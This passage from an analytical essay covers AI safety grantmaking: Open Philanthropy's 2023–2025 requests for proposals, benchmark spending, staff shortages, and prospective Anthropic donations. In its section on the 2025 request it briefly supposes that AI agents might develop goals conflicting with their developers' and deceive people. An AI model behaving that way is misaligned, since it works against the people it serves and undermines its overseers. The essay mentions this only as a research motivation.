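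Another complaint is that evaluations took too much of the budget. In a late-2025 job advertisement, Coefficient Giving put its technical safety grants for 2024 at $40 million, somewhat less than Berger's figures. If nearly all of the $25 million falls in 2024, one kind of project took about 62% of the total. The reasons given in the slides for this priority are that governments and companies were basing safety decisions on capability tests, and that tests of agents were especially neglected.

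The share was also large because the total was small, and Berger later said that Open Philanthropy had been spending too slowly. Fewer benchmark grants would not necessarily have led to more grants for other research. The benchmarks did use up staff time, so Cotra's own concession about the ten other areas is the stronger version of this complaint.

The $25 million did not solve the problem. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy opened another request, *Request for Proposals: Improving Capability Evaluations*, which begins from the premise that capability evaluations are "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

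### The broad call of 2025

Open Philanthropy took a much broader approach to technical safety research in 2025. Its *Request for Proposals: Technical AI Safety Research* planned for roughly $40 million in grants over five months, and substantially more if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from computing costs to a new research organisation.

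Open Philanthropy had two motivations. The first was that AI agents might soon do most office work, and might accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. Researchers could prepare by provoking such behaviour in the laboratory and learning to catch it. The second was superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Many safety techniques work only if the AI can't outsmart the people who check it, so Open Philanthropy wanted research that might lead to techniques that don't depend on this.

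The request listed 21 research areas in five groups. The first three covered attacking safety measures to find their weak points, studying how models might deceive people, and trying to read what happens inside a model. The fourth was for theories that predict a model's behaviour without a detailed understanding of it, and the fifth was for work that didn't fit the other groups. Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favourites and set a high bar for proposals in three.

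One of those three was entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, which is odd given the second motivation. Other areas also served that aim, particularly the theoretical ones, and ambitious new ideas may be harder to judge. But Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, and did not present it as a ranking of what mattered most. Cotra had wanted the staff to form their own views of research before funding it, but relying on those views means that good work outside their knowledge may miss out on funding.

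Applicants only had to send 300 words at first and could expect a reply within two weeks. Open Philanthropy encouraged them to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant, because the request was "partly an experiment to inform us about the demand for funding". The number of applications is therefore one of the request's main results.

Neither that number nor the total awarded appears to be public. In late 2025 Coefficient Giving told job applicants that it had received "substantial interest" from researchers. It said it wanted to reopen the request, perhaps permanently, but had to "aggressively triage" proposals because it had too few grantmakers. This suggests that researchers sent more proposals than the staff could handle, though few of them may have been good. Comments under the announcement, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* (2025), list common failings, such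 as not reading the eligibility criteria and showing no experience with machine learning projects.

The UK AI Security Institute reports that it received more than 800 applications to a comparable fund, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees. Plenty of researchers therefore want money for alignment work, but it is harder to say how many of the other 740 or so applications deserved funding.

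### What each request can show about leverage

| | Agent benchmarks | Wider effects of language models | Technical safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | November 2023 | November 2023 | Early 2025 |
| Main deadline or closure | July 2024 | May 2024 | April 2025 |
| Scope | One kind of project | Trials, polls, forecasts and more | 21 research areas |
| Planned spending | No total announced | No total announced | About $40 million |
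| Awarded | $25 million | $2–3 million | Not published |

The benchmark request should be the easiest to judge by uptake, because people either use a benchmark or don't. Open Philanthropy's grant pages describe each project's purpose but don't track who used the result. Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks* (2025) records another $265,000 for the researcher behind the Illinois project, so the funder at least wanted more of his work.

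Open Philanthropy published the 2025 request with a guide that suggests about a hundred projects. In a comment on Mendel's *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025), a recruitment post from his time at Coefficient Giving, one reader says they use the request to help people who want to move into the field decide what to work on. A well-written request can apparently influence research that the funder never pays for.

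The 2025 request was also better designed to bring in new researchers, since it invited people who had "barely thought about" the topics. In a comment on the same post, another Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote that Mendel had funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. This is a colleague's impression of Mendel's grants for theory and research into models' inner workings, not of the 2025 request as a whole. Good Ventures lists a $1.1 million grant with a similar aim, for Redwood to work with outside researchers on projects related to the request. The benchmark money, by contrast, went largely to established academics, some of whom already worked on agents.

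For the same reason, some of the benchmarks might have appeared without Open Philanthropy. That seems most likely for tests of office work or programming, which help companies sell agents, and less likely for independent tests of hacking. The 2025 request could provide better evidence because it left Coefficient Giving with many short proposals, including many it turned down. Checking how many rejected projects went ahead with other funding would give a rough idea of how much the grants changed.

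## Whether money, projects or grantmakers limit the giving

When Coefficient Giving couldn't keep up with the proposals it received in 2025, it blamed a shortage of grantmakers. At other times its staff have blamed a shortage of good projects, and in October 2025 they appealed for more donors. In any year, a funder can give away no more than the smallest of three amounts: what its donors will release, what its staff have time to investigate, and what can be used by projects that meet its funding bar, the minimum expected good per dollar it will accept. Extra money therefore does little for a funder whose staff are already behind.

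The limits also affect one another. A lower funding bar makes more projects eligible, and a grantmaker with spare time can recruit someone to start a new project.

### Who blamed what

While setting up Open Philanthropy's new technical team, before the 2025 request opened, Favaloro replied to a critic who had called the organisation's technical funding surprisingly small. He agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held it back, but said that when the organisation looked for grants it was missing, it was somewhat surprised at how few excellent ones were "shovel-ready". Muehlhauser similarly wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that millions of dollars were available for one kind of work on catastrophic AI risk, but that his team had found only a few opportunities above its bar "despite years of searching".

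In March 2025 Berger gave two reasons why Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly on technical safety. First, it had struggled to make senior hires, and Favaloro took over the technical grants after a search for an outside expert to run them failed. Second, it had been disappointed with earlier technical grants, and Berger admitted that it had been slow to see how AI progress was changing the returns. This disappointment was a judgement about value rather than a shortage of money, projects or grantmakers, but it may have made the hiring problem worse by giving Open Philanthropy less reason to hire. Information security also suffered because it had no clear owner on the staff in recent years, although Open Philanthropy had recognised its importance early.

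From November 2025, the staff mostly said that having too few grantmakers limited the giving. Mendel wrote that month that the technical team had three grant investigators and would make over $140 million in grants in 2025, up from $40 million in 2024. In May 2026, Muehlhauser wrote that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without the hire, he said, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Both men were advertising jobs, and Muehlhauser had just extended his application deadline because too few people had applied.

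In September 2026 Coefficient Giving said a lack of staff time was the main thing preventing it from scaling its impact. Oehlsen evidently wrote that statement, because its author had begun leading the AI and biosecurity grants 18 months earlier. Berger had announced in March 2025 that she was taking on AI, and her Coefficient Giving staff profile puts her in charge of both fields. She also wrote that there were more promising projects than people to work on them, which means a shortage of grantees. The organisation had just launched Project Tailwind to find founders, especially among people working at AI companies.

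Others agree that a shortage of grantmakers limits the giving, though most of them have a stake in the answer. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* states that "There simply aren't enough grantmakers", but 80,000 Hours is funded largely by grants. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes grantmaker capacity as a bigger bottleneck than money, and the project behind it hopes to train new grantmakers. A grantmaker who left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team in early 2026 offers better evidence. He regularly saw proposals that were plausibly above the funding bar wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people investigate AI safety grants worldwide, but he spent only 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it.

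### What one more grantmaker adds

Even if Muehlhauser's $30 million is right, a new hire adds less than that, because Open Philanthropy would otherwise grant the money later. If a one-year delay makes a dollar 20% less useful, the hire is worth about $6 million in grants. The figure is higher if delay makes the money even less useful, as it would if dangerous AI were only a few years away, or if the money would otherwise stay unspent indefinitely.

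Grantmakers can also help by changing what people ask for. Mendel gives the example of Jason Gross, a researcher who asked him for $10,000 about a year before the post to buy computing power for an experiment. Mendel spoke to him several times and encouraged him to plan something bigger. Those conversations, which also included Rajashree Agrawal, led to a $1 million grant to try to found something ambitious in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program meets its specification. Gross and Agrawal went on to found Theorem. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator accepted the company, which then raised money at one of the highest valuations in its cohort.

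Theorem's founders say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. Few grant stories include recipients' accounts of what would have happened otherwise. But Mendel chose the example, and Theorem's high valuation shows that investors expect profits, which doesn't mean its work will make AI safer. The valuation may also mean that Theorem could have found private money from the start if someone had encouraged its founders to look for it.

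MATS, the training programme, is an older example of a project that a funder would have missed by waiting for polished applications from established groups. Berger recalls that Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project run by some students. It had no permanent full-time staff, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now takes about 100 people at a time.

Mendel claims more broadly that his team tripled its headcount in a year, roughly tripled its grants, and thought the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If that is right, staffing limited the team's giving over that range, since a shortage of good projects would have forced the extra grantmakers to settle for worse ones. It would also mean that the smaller team had been missing some of the best grants as well as borderline ones.

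But the people who judged the grants' quality had also chosen them, and they judged it within months, while research can take years to show results. The pool of good projects was probably also growing, since Berger thought AI progress was making technical research more productive. A few large grants can also raise the total with little extra searching. The $36.6 million for Redwood in November 2025 would account for about a quarter of the $140 million, and the funder already knew Redwood well. Outside reviewers could test the claim better by rating grants from both years without knowing which year each came from.

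The funder's own procedures also affect how much money each grantmaker can give out. Oehlsen reported in September 2026 that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Staff took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute, led by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, meant to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks, a category that includes biosecurity, came in 2026. These changes suggest that caution caused part of the earlier staff shortage. That caution presumably stopped some bad grants, and faster approvals will let a few more through.

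Hiring standards are also partly a choice. Mendel said the team wants people who could succeed as researchers, and that most of them would rather stay in research. When he got his own offer, he was the only remaining candidate. He expected a slightly lower bar in the next round but feared that lowering it much further would do slow, diffuse damage. He acknowledged that this could be the wrong trade-off. Muehlhauser said that generalist jobs often suit people straight out of university, but that he can take on only so many before he needs more managers. A reader pointed out that the four young hires he named had all gone to Harvard or Oxford.

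### Alexander's five organisations

In a 2026 reply to Muehlhauser, the blogger Scott Alexander found the staff shortage hard to reconcile with what he saw. Only as a proof of concept, he named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well by Coefficient Giving's own standards: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell.

Alexander had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder backed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its temporary grantmakers investigate for a month or two, then direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this approach works, and that the smaller fund may be doing harm and should stop if the work is too hard to do well in that time.

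Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap.

| Reason for the gap | What is in short supply |
|---|---|
| The group wants more of its budget from other donors | Other donors' money |
| It could do some good with more, but not enough to clear the bar | Money, or better uses for it |
| It became able to use more soon after its last grant | Grantmakers' time |
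| It is waiting for staff to consider a renewal or expansion | Grantmakers' time |

Only the last two reasons are staff shortages. The second reason is the hardest to classify, because a funder needs a bar only when its money is limited. A funder with unlimited money would pay for anything that did more good than harm. When Coefficient Giving's staff say money isn't the limit, they mean they have more than they can spend on grants that meet their current bar.

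This also answers Alexander's dilemma, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund can do good with quick grants that a more demanding funder could rightly turn down. Muehlhauser added that his staff sometimes know something discouraging about a group, and he wondered whether grantmakers with more time and context would make the same decisions as the smaller fund.

Alexander's point is strongest for renewals, because the staff already know those groups and could increase their budgets after a short check. But Muehlhauser expected his new hires to spend probably most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, which means identifying missing projects and recruiting founders for them. He had already closed a request for proposals on governance so that staff could do this work. It takes far more time per dollar than renewals, so $30 million per hire is a demanding target. New hires may therefore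 do little to shorten the queue Alexander complained about, but the faster approvals of 2026 should shorten it.

But five grants of $10 million would total $50 million, about a twentieth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Alexander's list shows that some money could be given out quickly, but Coefficient Giving would need many more lists like it to spend at its current rate.

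### Why a funder short of staff wants more donors

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving appealed for new donors partly to fund groups that Good Ventures couldn't or wouldn't fully support. Coefficient Giving's staff already knew many of these groups, so a new donor could support them without a long investigation. This mostly explains why a funder that couldn't place its own money asked others for more.

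In early 2025, a recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round guessed that organisations outside Good Ventures' scope faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as others did, which supports the idea that they were short of money. His estimate overlaps with the lower part of the range of 2 to 5 that Coefficient Giving claimed for outside donors. The fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in that round, but it gave more than $19 million and still left funding gaps.

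The appeal's broadest argument, that AI safety as a whole was underfunded, is still in tension with the shortage of grantmakers. Donors who rely on Coefficient Giving to find and check new projects compete for the same staff time. By May 2026 it was advising dozens of AI safety funders, some with billions to give. Donors can relieve the shortage by hiring a grantmaker, but sending only money may lengthen the wait for staff time.

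Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that the case for donating was getting stronger because there was more useful work to fund and it was becoming awkward for one or a few big funders to cover everything in such a prominent field. He gave the example of his own ties to Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, which could create a real or perceived conflict of interest for a group that took Open Philanthropy's money.

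Wiblin guessed that most people who could get a job in the field would do more good there than by donating. Karnofsky answered "Maybe", and said that the jobs included ordinary legal and business roles at AI companies. He worked for a company that hires for such roles, but if there are as many of them as he suggested, fewer people have to settle for donating.

### Better judgement, more funders or more advocacy

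Some critics think the funder has the wrong kind of grantmaker. After three calls with Coefficient Giving, one of them concluded that it could fund work on the hardest parts of alignment, but that most of its grantmakers lacked the technical understanding to recognise such work. He guessed that hiring one person who had that understanding and could explain it to colleagues might more than double the amount of really well-directed money.

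Mendel partly conceded the point in his own post, writing that lines of work were often missing for lack of time or expertise. But researchers disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so a hire who satisfied this critic might look misguided to others. The critic also admitted that most people who share his views are bad at presenting the other side's case. He sent the funder about ten names, many of them people who didn't want to leave research but would consider distributing some of the funder's money part-time. This could add judgement without more full-time staff.

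A philanthropy adviser has argued for more funders, and would rather have two Coefficient Givings than one twice as big. He has sat in strategy meetings where charities asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. If a dominant funder misjudges a project, often nobody else is large enough to rescue it. He also doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving each year. He acknowledges that he earns his living advising donors and runs a small fund.

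If two funders split the existing grantmakers between them, they would make more independent decisions but wouldn't give away more money. The adviser expects new foundations to poach staff from old ones at first. They would relieve the shortage of grantmakers only by recruiting people who don't yet make AI grants, and those people would probably make more mistakes early on. One new fund, Lightcone Commons, uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method but aims to work faster, with four rounds a year. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Tallinn and Moskovitz are among its first donors, so it adds new decision-makers more than new money.

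Money may be the limit for advocacy. A writer who is starting an advice service for donors argues that research charities have plenty of money while lobbying groups remain badly short of it. American law bars private foundations such as Good Ventures from funding political campaigns and tightly restricts their support for lobbying, so more grantmakers would not enable Good Ventures to close that gap. Individuals can fund such work themselves, but whether they should is less clear, because Berger suspected that safety advocates had helped to provoke the backlash of 2024.

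### The money from Anthropic

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, put the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares at $112 billion. The company also matches share donations from its roughly 5,300 employees with its own stock, but many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Berger told Semafor in September that, with donations depending on so many individuals, "we have basically no idea what the future would bring".

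Even a small part of the pledge would strain the present supply of grantmakers. If the founders gave away a tenth of the $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.1 billion a year, roughly as much as Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. At $30 million per grantmaker, distributing it would take 37 people, and the whole world may have only 30 to 60. Donors who don't get advice in time may put the money in donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on to charities.

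The shares could also lose much of their value before anyone sells them. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter reported that Claude had put the chance at 10%, but said they would have guessed higher themselves. Chen suspected that existing funders, including Moskovitz, were heavily exposed to AI as well. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though according to Pollard he and Tuna moved that stake to an undisclosed non-profit in 2025.

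A fall of 80% would cut the founders' pledge to about $22 billion, still more than four times what 80,000 Hours estimates philanthropists had given to AI safety in total by mid-2026. The greater danger is to organisations that expand before the money arrives. When FTX's foundation collapsed in 2022, people who had left their jobs to start safety projects had to compete for much less money, and grantmakers raised their bar for funding.
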